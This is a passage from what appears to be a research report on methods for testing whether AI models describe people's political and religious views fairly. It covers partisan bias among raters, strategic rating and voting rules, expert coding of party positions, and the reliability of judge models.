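| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the news favoured the other. They disagreed partly about what the programmes had contained, but still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for that. Someone who believes the truth lies almost entirely with her side, like the PARETO participant who wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider, can remember a balanced report perfectly and still call it unfair.

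The neutral students' averages were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, so the coverage may have been somewhat biased against Israel. Vallone and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the better-informed neutrals' ratings were about midway between those of the two sides. The experiment had no independent measure of fairness, so it shows that the two sides can't both have been right, but not how wrong either was.

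Students who considered themselves more knowledgeable saw more bias against their own side. Campaign leaders and theologians may therefore be harsher raters than ordinary people who hold the view. They could be right to be harsher, since they know more about what a statement leaves out.

Partisans don't always see news coverage as hostile to their side. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues had asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate press articles after the 1980 election, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those supporters still cared much about the election. Other researchers have since found the effect on topics such as abortion and global warming, and a meta-analysis cited in *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) found it to be small to moderate.

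That paper also reports two experiments in which 1,197 Americans read the same balanced article about gun regulation. The researchers told some participants that a journalist had written it, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together. People saw less hostility in the article when they thought an AI was the sole author, but only if their attitude to AI was negative or moderate. The researchers had expected this effect among people who liked AI. Both experiments took place in late 2022, so opinions of AI authors may have changed a good deal since.

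A model's reputation can also affect how people see it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Treatments designed to make ChatGPT seem biased against a participant's party increased this belief among both Republicans and Democrats, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

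In the slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats and Republicans both saw a leftward lean in the same models. The hostile media effect therefore can't fully explain complaints about AI, because it would lead the two parties to accuse the same models of opposite slants. Polarization Research Lab reports that telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans, so raters evidently responded to the text as well as to their loyalties.

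The effect should also be weaker for a statement of one side's case than for a report on a dispute, because the statement contains no opposing arguments for raters to resent. It is a bigger concern when people who hold the view rate a model's whole answer, including the rebuttal.

### Cheering for a side

Most research on expressive answers concerns facts. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about figures such as the unemployment rate, and some may know that their answers are wrong. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers, and the researchers concluded that the gap in beliefs may be more illusory than real.

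The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found an even clearer case when they showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. About 15 percent of Republicans, compared with 4 percent of Democrats, said that Trump's plainly smaller crowd was the larger one. That difference is hard to explain without some deliberate misreporting.

However, people who change an answer when paid were not necessarily lying before. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, notes that people may construct their answers on the spot instead of reporting beliefs they already hold. If so, a payment might just make them think harder. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincerity limited and ambiguous. They argue that people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for an unchanging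 loyalty. A Republican who gives up a claim about unemployment for a dollar may find another reason to support his party.

The amount of cheering also varies by topic. Graham and Yair (2023) found very little among people who said that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election, which suggests that most of them really believe it. After Trump's 2024 victory, Graham offered partisans money for correct economic forecasts, which they couldn't look up. He found no evidence of expressive answers, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Across 44 American studies, payments and similar treatments reduced the average gap between the parties from about 19 percent of the response scale to about 14 percent. A distortion of 5 percent of the scale would be 0.2 points on a five-point rating scale, enough to matter for a statement near the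 pass mark.

Researchers can't pay holders for correct endorsements, because there is no answer key for whether a statement is fair to someone's view, but they can let people express their loyalty first. A diner who had terrible food and excellent service may call the service terrible too if he is asked only about the service. Researchers could likewise ask an opponent of abortion how strongly she opposes it before asking whether a paragraph states her position fairly. In studies of factual beliefs, such questions have had only small effects on average, but they are easy to add. Researchers shouldn't ask about AI companies first, though, since that would hint at who wrote the paragraph.

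### How few raters it takes

None of these experiments tested whether people rate AI statements strategically. Participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* had a possible motive, because the consent form said their answers would help build AI for people across political perspectives. The researchers screened for rushed surveys, bots and off-topic comments, but these checks wouldn't catch a careful participant who lied.

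Participants' ratings give a rough limit on the effect of outright sabotage. Only 4 percent of their evaluations of balanced answers averaged 0.25 or less across the seven survey statements. Even if saboteurs gave all of these, removing them would raise the overall approval of balanced answers by no more than 0.03. This count would miss a participant who only lowered a 4 to a 3.

A few saboteurs can still decide a close result. Suppose ten sincere raters give a statement eight 4s and two 5s, for a mean of 4.2. If one newcomer gives it a 1, the mean falls to 3.91, below a pass mark of 4. In general, if $N$ sincere raters have a mean of $m$ and the pass mark is $T$, the number of newcomers answering 1 that it takes to fail the statement is the smallest whole number above

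$$\frac{N(m - T)}{T - 1}$$

With ten sincere raters this is $10 \times 0.2 / 3 \approx 0.67$, so one newcomer is enough. With 100 sincere raters and the same mean, it takes seven. Larger samples therefore help against a single saboteur but not against a group that makes up a fixed share of the sample.

A pass mark of 4 also makes it easier to fail a good statement than to pass a bad one. A 1 is three points below the mark and a 5 is only one point above it, so it takes three 5s to offset a single 1.

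The result under a median rule is much harder to change. The median of the original ten ratings is 4. It stays at 4 after nine newcomers answer 1, and falls below the pass mark only when a tenth does the same. But like a majority rule, a median rule hides very low ratings.

### What Moulin proved about medians

The economist Hervé Moulin's classic 1980 result on median rules applies when the possible outcomes lie on a line and each person has *single-peaked* preferences. That is, she has a favourite outcome and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the rule picks the median of everyone's reported favourites, nobody can get an outcome she prefers by misreporting her favourite.

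Suppose three raters want a statement to score 2, 4 and 5, and its score is the median of their ratings. If they all rate honestly, the score is 4. The first rater would like a lower score, but reporting 1 instead of 2 leaves it at 4, and reporting 5 raises it to 5. If the score were the mean, she could lower it from 3.67 to 3.33 by reporting 1.

Moulin also described all the rules with this property that treat raters equally, use only their reported favourites and never choose an outcome when everyone prefers another. With $n$ raters, each such rule takes the median of their reports and $n-1$ fixed votes that the designer chooses in advance:

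$$\text{score} = \text{median}(x_1, \dots, x_n,\; a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

The fixed votes let researchers set a stricter standard than a simple majority. With ten raters, they could set six fixed votes at 1 and three at 5, so that the score reaches 4 only if at least seven raters give a 4 or 5. A rule that requires 70 percent approval can therefore resist exaggeration as well as the ordinary median does.

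Under Moulin's theorem, raters have no reason to misreport the score they want a statement to get, but that score may differ from the one they think it deserves. Suppose a strategic rater thinks a statement deserves a 4 but wants the model to get a 1. If she reports 1, she is being honest in Moulin's sense, but she is misreporting her judgment of the statement, which the test is meant to measure.

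The result also assumes a fixed group of raters, so it doesn't apply when someone recruits friends or creates fake accounts. It doesn't cover a rater who wants one model to beat another either, because the score she prefers for the first model depends on the second's score.

### The temptation to flatter

Holders may also rate a statement too generously. They may prefer a statement that leaves out the unpopular parts of their view to a complete one. A holder might endorse the incomplete one strategically, because she hopes the public will read it, or sincerely, because she considers the omitted parts unimportant. In either case, a developer who wanted a higher endorsement rate would have an incentive to make the model describe every view in a way that appeals to the public.

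Researchers could measure this with three versions of a statement. They would first use a separate survey to find opponents of abortion who believe that life begins at conception and would ban abortion even after rape. Each of these people would then read one version, chosen at random:

- **Plain:** Life begins at conception, so the law should forbid abortion, including after rape.
- **Flattering:** Life begins at conception, so every child deserves protection and every mother deserves support.
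- **Subtly wrong:** Life begins with the first heartbeat, so the law should forbid abortion from then on, including after rape.

The wrong version should make the view look about as attractive as the plain version does. If the error made the view look cruel, holders might reject the statement as unflattering without noticing the error. The researchers should check beforehand how attractive outsiders find each version, since a later starting point for the ban could make the view seem milder.

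These invented endorsement rates show what the test could reveal:

| Possible finding | Plain | Flattering | Subtly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders want a complete and accurate statement | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Holders notice errors but prefer flattery | 60% | 85% | 25% |
| Holders endorse almost anything friendly | 84% | 86% | 82% |

In the last case, the model's endorsement rate would be almost no evidence of its accuracy. In the middle case, the rate would help catch errors but not omissions.

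A rater may prefer the flattering version in good faith. Pregnancies after rape are a small share of all pregnancies, so she might reasonably think a short statement needn't mention them. Researchers could check for a double standard by asking the same raters about a statement of their opponents' view that leaves out its least popular part, such as support for some late abortions. A rater who calls that omission unfair but accepts the one about rape is probably protecting her side.

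### Defences and what they assume

Hiding the source keeps prejudice against AI from affecting the ratings. It also makes sabotage harder when the pass rule compares the model with a member baseline. A saboteur who can't tell the texts apart may rate them all 1, which, like a false holder's indiscriminate ratings, shrinks the difference between the model's scores and the baseline that he hoped to widen. But hiding the source works only if raters can't recognise a model's prose, and it doesn't prevent loyalty to the view itself from affecting the ratings.

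Researchers can catch people who endorse everything by planting wrong statements, such as a paragraph saying that opponents of abortion want it to be available on request. This assumes the researchers know what holders of the view reject. An obvious plant catches only careless or indiscriminate raters, while a subtle one may exclude genuine holders who are unsure of the doctrine. A strategic rater can answer the plants correctly and lie about everything else. To catch people who rate everything low, researchers could show each rater a statement she wrote some weeks earlier. A rating of 1 for her own words would be suspicious, though she might recognise them and rate them higher to avoid suspicion.

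Pairwise choice limits how much harm any one person can do. Raters choose which of two statements describes their view better, so nobody can exaggerate by giving a 1. If 100 sincere raters split evenly between a model's statement and a member's, adding seven saboteurs reduces the model's share from 50 to about 47 percent. When a majority decides between only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. Pairwise choice still assumes that raters judge which statement is fairer, not which one they think the model wrote. The winner may also be only the better of two poor statements.

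### Paying for honesty without an answer key

The psychologist and economist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to subjective questions in 2004. In his *Bayesian truth serum*, each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Someone who chooses answer $k$ earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

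Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, $y_j$ is this person's prediction for answer $j$, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose holders of a view must say whether a statement of it is fair. They all know that the statement is equally likely to be good, in which case 80 percent of them would find it fair, or poor, in which case 40 percent would. A holder who finds it unfair takes her reaction as evidence that it is poor. She raises the chance of that from 50 to 75 percent and predicts that half of the holders will answer yes. A holder who finds it fair predicts that two thirds will answer yes.

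If everyone in a large group answers and predicts honestly, the first term of the formula gives these scores:

| | "Yes, it is fair" | "No, it isn't" |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is good | 0.24 | -0.59 |
| The statement is poor | -0.34 | 0.34 |

Someone who holds the view but finds the model's statement of it unfair has an expected score of 0.11 for answering no and -0.19 for answering yes out of loyalty. Someone who holds the view and finds the statement fair has an expected score of 0.05 for yes and -0.28 for no. Both do better on average by answering truthfully, even though nobody knows the right answer.

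Prelec's method is better suited to raters with mild loyalties than to raters determined to sabotage the test. His proof assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed and who treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's. Honesty is also a rater's best strategy only if the other raters are honest. A group that agrees to lie may lose nothing by it, and a campaigner who wants the model to fail may willingly give up a few cents to answer dishonestly.

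### Requiring agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, relies on a different protection. Users rate proposed notes as helpful or unhelpful, and a note generally appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. At its core, the system predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

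where $\mu$ is a general average, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ is how well the note suits the user's camp. The system estimates all of these from past ratings, without asking anyone's politics. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's appeal across camps, and this determines whether the note appears.

Suppose $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone, and the two camps have $f_u$ values of 1 and -1. One text gets an average of 1.0 from the first camp and 0.2 from the second, which gives $i_n = 0.3$ and $f_n = 0.4$. Another gets 0.7 from both, which gives $i_n = 0.4$ and $f_n = 0$. The second text ranks higher even if four fifths of the raters belong to the first camp and the first text therefore has the higher plain average, 0.84 against 0.70. (The real system also shrinks these estimates towards zero, which the example ignores.)

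In an endorsement test, the camps could be factions among people who hold the view, such as religious and secular opponents of abortion. A statement would then need support from both factions, so neither could pass it alone.

Researchers could also ask both supporters and opponents of legal abortion whether a text fairly states what opponents believe. Supporters would have a reason to object if the text left out the ban on abortion after rape, and opponents would object if its wording was contemptuous. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* relies on similar scrutiny, since it expects people to reject both weak arguments for their own side and misleading arguments for the other.

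This assumes that outsiders know the view well enough to judge a statement of it. If they believe a caricature, they may reject an accurate statement as too kind, so their objections should prompt a check against surveys of people who hold the view and shouldn't count as votes. Strategic raters can also hide their own views. Someone can rate twenty texts as a secular opponent would, then vote on the twenty-first as if he were one.

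## How holders' verdicts compare with expert coding

Loyalty and strategy can distort holders' ratings, so researchers may prefer judges with no stake in the view. In *expert coding*, trained coders or specialists follow written rules to assign a position to a text or group. Political scientists have placed parties this way for decades, but their placements aren't necessarily the truth, since two respected kinds of expert coding often place the same party differently. Neither kind was designed to test whether a description is fair to the people it describes.

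### How coders place a party

The Manifesto Project has data on election manifestos going back to 1945. A trained coder splits each manifesto into short statements and assigns each one to a category from a fixed list. "We will raise pensions and cut business taxes" counts as two statements. Researchers then calculate a position from the shares of the text in each category. For welfare, they can use

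$$\text{position} = \%\text{ for less welfare} - \%\text{ for more welfare}$$

where a higher number is further right. If 2 percent of a manifesto calls for less welfare and 6 percent for more, the party scores -4. If another party's shares are 1 and 3 percent, it scores -2 and looks more moderate, although both manifestos favour more welfare by three to one. The second party may simply have had more to say about something else. Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2023), in *Three sides of the same coin?*, call this confusion of emphasis with position the main criticism of manifesto data.

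In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, which began in 1999, political scientists use their knowledge of a country to place its parties on numbered scales, and the organisers average their answers. The experts can consider speeches and votes, so they can place a party on an issue its manifesto avoids. But their own politics may influence them, and they may know little about small or new parties.

Averaging experts' scores removes some errors. If six experts place a party at 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 9, the last one may have read the scale backwards. That score raises the mean from 3 to 4 but leaves the median at 3. No average can correct a misconception about the party's supporters that all six experts share.

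To check a coding scheme, researchers have two coders apply it to the same texts independently. The plain share of matching codes can mislead, because coders who use one category for nearly everything will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 sentences, and each marks 50 as favouring more welfare and 50 as not favouring it. They would agree on half by chance, so if they agree on 80, kappa is 0.6. If each coder instead marks 90 sentences as favouring more welfare, chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and agreeing on 80 sentences gives a kappa of about -0.11, slightly worse than chance.

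Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite research that found fairly low agreement among the Manifesto Project's coders, even experienced ones.

Coders may not need to be experts, however. In 2016, the political scientist Kenneth Benoit and four colleagues published a comparison of experts with online workers, using 18 British manifestos from 1987 to 2010. Both groups sorted sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither, then rated the economic sentences from left to right and the social ones from liberal to conservative. The manifesto positions calculated from the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 on economic policy and 0.92 on social policy.

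This is good evidence that ordinary people can apply clear rules to short texts, at least when researchers average many of their answers, but it isn't evidence that either group understood what the manifestos meant to the parties' supporters. Experts and online workers could agree that a sentence about family values is conservative without understanding why a churchgoer cares about it.

### Parties that place themselves

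Voting advice applications offer the closest direct comparison between holders and coders. These websites match users with parties by comparing their answers to statements such as "Government spending should be reduced in order to lower taxes". Coders can decide each party's answer, or the party can give its own.

According to the Dutch site StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, parties respond to a long list of draft statements and explain their answers, which the site's makers then check. Other sites rely on coders who read party documents. Another Dutch site, Kieskompas, introduced a combined method in 2006, in which the party and the coders each decide on the party's position and then try to resolve any differences.

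The EU Profiler, a website for the 2009 European elections that later became euandi, used the combined method across the European Union. Suppose a party says it completely agrees with keeping social programmes even if taxes rise, but coders find a promise of large tax cuts in its manifesto. The coders ask the party for more evidence and look for an answer that both accept. If they can't agree, the coders decide. The 2024 rules in euandi's *how does it work* also give the final decision to the country team. A party therefore can't block the result, unlike the interest groups in Texas, whose approval the briefing documents needed.

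About 40 percent of parties took part in 2009, 55 percent in 2014 and 54 percent in 2019. The rest did not challenge where the coders placed them.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues compared the final placements from all three elections with the expert survey and the manifesto data. The correlations were:

| Sources compared | Economic left and right | Cultural liberal and conservative | European integration |
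|---|---|---|---|
| Voting advice site and expert survey | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Voting advice site and manifesto data | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Expert survey and manifesto data | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The two purely expert methods, manifesto data and the expert survey, agreed with each other less than the voting advice site agreed with the survey. A researcher who used manifesto data as the truth could therefore mark many of the survey's placements wrong, and vice versa. The site's results don't fully separate holders' judgments from experts', though, because its own coders had a large say in its placements. The correlations also use the positions settled after any argument, so they don't show how often parties and coders disagreed at first.

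Parties may misplace themselves to appear closer to popular positions. A call for papers from the European Consortium for Political Research lists such manipulation among the drawbacks of one way of placing parties. In *The Iterative Expert Survey Approach for Estimating Parties' Policy Positions in VAAs*, Gemenis sees considerable drawbacks in both party questionnaires and manifesto coding, and proposes surveying experts in repeated rounds instead.

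Yet placements on the EU Profiler and euandi were closer to the expert survey's when the party had taken part. If parties had succeeded in disguising their positions, those placements should have been further from the survey's. Perhaps parties supplied useful evidence, or coders rejected their less plausible claims. Parties with clear positions may also have been more willing to take part, in which case their participation wasn't the cause of the closer match.

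The clearest difference in direction concerned left-wing socialist parties, which the expert survey placed much further left on economics than the voting advice site did. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest this was because the comparison used only two economic statements, both too general to separate radical socialists from moderate ones. The gap narrowed when they included all the available statements. Parties moderating their image could produce a similar gap, but manifesto data also tend to place extreme parties nearer the centre, without the parties answering any questions.

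Tests of AI models could also ask for evidence, but only from organisations. A party's position is public, so coders can reasonably ask for a speech or vote that supports it, whereas an individual opponent of abortion can't be expected to produce a document proving what she believes.

### Grading a model on Rawls and Nozick

Experts have a stronger claim to judge when the view belongs to a particular author. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether seven models from late 2024 could apply the theories of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst off. Nozick allows any inequality that arises from just acquisition and voluntary transfer, without violating anyone's rights.

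The researchers invented a world of sentient flat shapes so that the models couldn't copy an existing answer. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. They asked each model how Rawls, and then Nozick, would make this world just. Asghari and Biały graded the answers much as they would grade student essays, for recalling the theory, applying it and reflecting on the result.

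By their grades, five of the seven models applied Rawls well and four applied Nozick well. Only QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did well on all three criteria for both philosophers. Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's principle of benefiting the worst off to Nozick, a mistake any specialist would catch. Gemma-2-27B recalled Nozick's theory poorly but applied it correctly. A libertarian who read only its conclusion might endorse the answer, but an examiner would take marks off for the explanation.

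Asghari and Biały graded the answers against their own reading of the philosophers, and they don't report whether a second grader agreed. This matters because the marks look uneven. On the question about Rawls, the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both treated shapes with few angles as disadvantaged, when those shapes had the advantage. Llama's answer even included giving them priority for coveted positions, yet it got full credit for applying Rawls, while Qwen's got partial credit.

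Another specialist might also have been less impressed by QwQ-32B. Under its answer, shapes with few angles could keep their easier route to the council if the council's policies helped everyone else. This fits Rawls's concern for the worst off, but he also requires fair equality of opportunity for offices, and gives that requirement priority. Rawls scholars disagree about much larger questions, including whether his theory supports the welfare state or goes beyond it, so a test like this needs several graders and should report their agreement as a kappa.

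### What interest groups actually filed

American regulators must publish most proposed rules and invite comments before making them final, which leaves a large public record of what interest groups ask for. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used some of them to test five models, including GPT-5, the newest. The models read the provisions of proposed rules in 558 rulemakings and predicted what commenters would say, once without a role and once as each of seven groups, including industry, labour unions, advocacy organisations and individuals.

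Software divided the real comments into separate claims. For example, it found five in a 2019 comment by the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposed exempting a government database on insider threats from parts of the Privacy Act. One claim was that the exemption could stop employees from seeing or correcting their records.

The scoring then had three steps:

1. For each claim by a model, a program retrieved up to three similar claims from real comments on the same rulemaking.
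2. A language model acting as coder labelled each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing".
3. The researchers calculated an agreement rate from the first and last labels only:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}$$

A model's statement that the exemption could stop employees from correcting their records would be the same claim as the ACLU's. A statement that employees should have no such access would be an opposing claim. A statement that the department should review the exemption every five years would probably be labeled "related", and the pair would be excluded from the agreement rate.

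Most of the models' claims were left out of the agreement rate in this way. Of every 100 claims that GPT-5-mini wrote without a role, about 24 matched or opposed at least one real claim. Another 61 were on the topic of a real claim but made a different point, and 15 did not resemble any real claim. The model's agreement rate of 58 percent is based only on the 24, so it doesn't reflect whether the other 76 were sensible. Across all the models, with and without roles, the rate covered between 21 and 33 percent of claims.

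Leaving out the other claims is reasonable when measuring whose views a model's claims match, since a new point neither matches nor contradicts anyone's view. But it makes the agreement rate a poor measure of how well a model states a group's view. GPT-5 had the highest agreement rate, 66 percent, but the rate covered a smaller share of its claims than of any other model's.

The agreement rate is also uncertain because it depends on how the pairs are labeled. A person who labeled 52 of the pairs without seeing the existing labels matched them 87 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. But on a larger sample, four other language models confirmed only 18 to 33 percent of the "opposing" labels and mostly called those pairs "related". Changing a label from "opposing" to "related" removes the pair from the denominator and raises the agreement rate.

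A more direct test is whether a model writing as a union makes the claims that unions make. Spangher and colleagues found that models writing as a group matched that group's real claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and matched other groups' claims 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. Giving a model a role therefore barely helped it find that group's arguments.

The role did change which side the model took. GPT-5 agreed with unions' claims 76 percent of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51 percent when it wrote as an individual. This illustrates Wu and Bodhwani's general point that a model can respond strongly to a group's name without representing the group faithfully.

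When the models weren't assigned a role, they usually agreed with unions least. GPT-5-mini agreed with 65 percent of government bodies' claims and 48 percent of unions' claims. Other commenters often disagree with unions too, so this may not be a bias peculiar to models. In a rough check with claims from other rulemakings, real commenters agreed with unions 14 percent of the time and with every other group 23 to 36 percent of the time. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, which other groups raised much less often.

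GPT-5-mini also wrote more like an official than a member of the public. About 60 percent of its claims were procedural, compared with 16 percent of people's. Moral arguments made up 4.5 percent of its claims and 27 percent of people's. Someone who objects to a rule because she thinks it is morally wrong might find a model's proposed reporting deadline acceptable and still not recognise it as her objection.

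Even if a statement matched the filings perfectly, that wouldn't show that a group's members endorse it. A union writes its comment to persuade a regulator, so it may leave out reasons that matter to members but carry no legal weight. Every union might also endorse a claim that none of them filed, and only the unions can say whether they do.

### When holders and coders disagree

If holders and coders judge the same statements, there are four possible results. The numbers here are invented:

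| Most holders | Coders | Example | Statements out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | Accurate | "Vegans don't eat meat, eggs or dairy products." | 60 |
| Endorse | Inaccurate | "For Catholics, the bread and wine at Mass are symbols." | 15 |
| Reject | Accurate | "Opponents of abortion want the law to stop women from ending pregnancies." | 10 |
| Reject | Inaccurate | "Libertarians want the state to run more of the economy." | 15 |

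Holders and coders agree on 75 of the 100 statements. Since holders endorse 75 and coders call 70 accurate, they would agree on 60 by chance, so kappa is about 0.38. This suggests that the two groups aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show which is right about the 25 statements on which they disagree.

In the Catholic example, coders who follow the Church's official texts would mark the sentence wrong, although most of the Catholics in Pew's 2019 survey agreed with it. Forty-three percent of all the Catholics surveyed said the bread and wine are symbols and believed the Church teaches this. Another 22 percent said they are symbols though they knew the Church teaches otherwise.

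The coders are right to correct the 43 percent about what the Church teaches, but they have no grounds to correct the 22 percent, who described their own belief accurately and know that it differs from the doctrine. A better statement would give both the Church's teaching and what many American Catholics believe. Coders can check the first against official texts, and researchers can check the second by surveying Catholics.

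This suggests asking members separately what they believe and what their church or party teaches. Coders can show that a member is wrong about the teaching, but to show that she is wrong about her own belief, they would need evidence that she had misread the question or wasn't being sincere.

The sentence about abortion states the position correctly, so a coder whose rules cover only the position would accept it. But most people who hold the view do so because they believe the fetus has a right to live. Because the sentence never mentions the fetus, it seems to them to describe a wish to control women.

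Coding rules encourage omissions like this because they reduce a text to a few categories. Spangher and colleagues gave each real claim one main type of concern, though they acknowledge that many claims have several. In one of their examples, the writer objects to letting religious organisations require people who need lifesaving services to attend religious activities. The label was "religious", but the writer may have cared mostly about fairness to the poor. Two coders could agree on every label, with a kappa of 1, and still fail to record that concern.

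Holders can also reject an accurate sentence because it is unflattering, so their rejection doesn't prove that coders have missed something. Researchers could find out by testing the statement in parts. Suppose 90 percent of opponents of abortion confirm that they want it to be illegal, but only 30 percent endorse the sentence about stopping women. The sentence has their position right, so they must object to its wording or to what it leaves out. The researchers could then add that opponents believe the fetus has a right to live. If endorsement rises to 80 percent, the coders had missed a reason that holders consider essential. If it stays at 30 percent, the researchers should try different wording before concluding that holders reject the sentence only because it is unflattering.

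### Views that include a false claim

"Accurate" can mean that a statement describes a view correctly or that what the view says about the world is true. The two come apart when holders believe something false. Some opponents of vaccine mandates, for example, believe that vaccines cause autism, although large studies have found no link. A fair statement has to report this belief without asserting it:

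| Wording | Reports the belief | Asserts the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines cause autism, so parents should be free to refuse them." | Yes | Yes |
| "Some opponents of mandates believe that vaccines cause autism, and say parents should be free to refuse them." | Yes | No |
| "Opponents of mandates say parents should be free to refuse vaccines." | No | No |

The third wording is accurate, which makes it tempting, but it omits the fear of autism that might lead a mother to oppose mandates. Omitting that fear might also make the view look more respectable than it is, which other opponents may welcome.

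The word "some" also matters. If a fifth of opponents believe in the link, "opponents believe that vaccines cause autism" misrepresents the other four fifths. Neither vaccine scientists nor a handful of campaigners can say what share of opponents believe in the link, so researchers need to survey opponents.

When a model reports a false claim, it should usually add that the claim is false, preferably in a separate sentence. "Opponents falsely claim" combines a report and a correction, so a holder who rejects the phrase may be objecting to either. If the correction is separate, researchers can ask holders to judge the report and scientists to judge the correction, which holders shouldn't be able to veto.

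Some test formats make this separation difficult. In an ideological Turing test, the imitator writes as a believer, so the text states believers' claims as fact. The one-sided answers in the PARETO study also stated arguments as facts, which did limited harm because the issues were mostly about values. On vaccines, the same approach would produce medical misinformation, and holders might well prefer it to a version that attributes the claims to them. Researchers could show every rater a line before the text saying that it presents the beliefs of people who oppose mandates.

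A model asked why people oppose vaccine mandates has to include the belief that vaccines cause autism, but if asked for the best case against mandates, it can leave that out and argue from bodily freedom.

### Which judge for which question

Experts and holders are good at different things, so the choice of judge should follow from what the researchers want to know:

| Question | Suitable judge |
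|---|---|
| What does a manifesto or an official doctrine say? | Trained coders who read the documents, with measured agreement |
| What would an author's theory imply in a new case? | Several specialists, grading independently |
| What do people who hold the view believe, and how many believe each part? | A representative sample of holders |
| Does the statement give their reasons fairly? | Holders |
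| Has a group made this argument in public? | Coders with access to its filings and speeches |
| Is a factual claim within the view true? | Specialists in the subject of the claim |

A single answer often raises several of these questions. An answer about why Catholics oppose abortion might quote the Church's teaching, describe what parishioners think and mention a medical claim. Theologians could judge the first part, ordinary Catholics the second and doctors the third, but a combined score would not show which part had failed.

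It is better for holders and experts to judge all the statements independently. Experts are usually quicker and easier to recruit, but if they screened the statements and holders saw only the ones that passed, researchers would lose every statement that experts wrongly rejected. If the budget doesn't allow both groups to judge everything, holders should at least see a random sample of the statements that experts rejected.

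## Judge models that stand in for the group

Experts are quicker to consult than a sample of people who hold the view, and a language model is quicker still. Developers use *judge models* to predict or replace human ratings mainly because developers run tests so often. OvertonBench, the coverage test, uses about 3,600 human ratings to score each model. A developer comparing 20 trial versions of a model would need more than 70,000 ratings, then a new set after the next round of training.

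Some judge models predict what a particular person would say about a text, and researchers can check the prediction by asking that person. Others apply a rubric, a written set of grading rules, without consulting anyone who holds the view.

### Predicting one person's rating

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants rated models' answers to OvertonBench's 15 political questions. For each prediction, Gemini was given the question, the answer, the participant's written view, and the participant's ratings of the seven other models' answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for a baseline that averaged the participant's seven other ratings. The rank correlation with participants' actual ratings was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.64 for the baseline.

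The baseline does this well without using any text, but it can't tell which answers a person prefers. It predicts each rating by averaging the person's other seven. If someone's eight ratings add up to 28, the baseline predicts 23/7, or about 3.3, for an answer she rated 5, and 25/7, or about 3.6, for one she rated 3. Before rounding, it always ranks a person's answers in the reverse of her own order. Its predictions still correlate well with the ratings overall because some people rate everything higher than others do. A judge could therefore achieve a low error by learning how generous each person is, while learning little about which answers state her view.

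A pilot with 250 ratings suggests that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, relied heavily on a person's past ratings. It was off by 1.38 points when given only the person's age, sex, ethnicity and politics, by 1.05 when given only their written view, and by 0.59 when given only their other ratings. Adding the written view to the ratings didn't help (0.64). The judge therefore works best for people who have already rated several answers to the same question, so it can extend a human study but is a poor substitute for one.

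### Scoring a model that nobody has rated

To see whether the judge could score a new model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and ranked all eight again. They did this for each model in turn. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original ranking.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because seven of the eight models keep their human ratings every time. If the replaced model moves $m$ places, $m$ others each move one place, and the rank correlation is

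$$\rho = 1 - \frac{m^2 + m}{84}$$

A move of three places still gives 0.86. Even a judge that put the replaced model in a random place would average about 0.84.

The scores themselves are a harder test:

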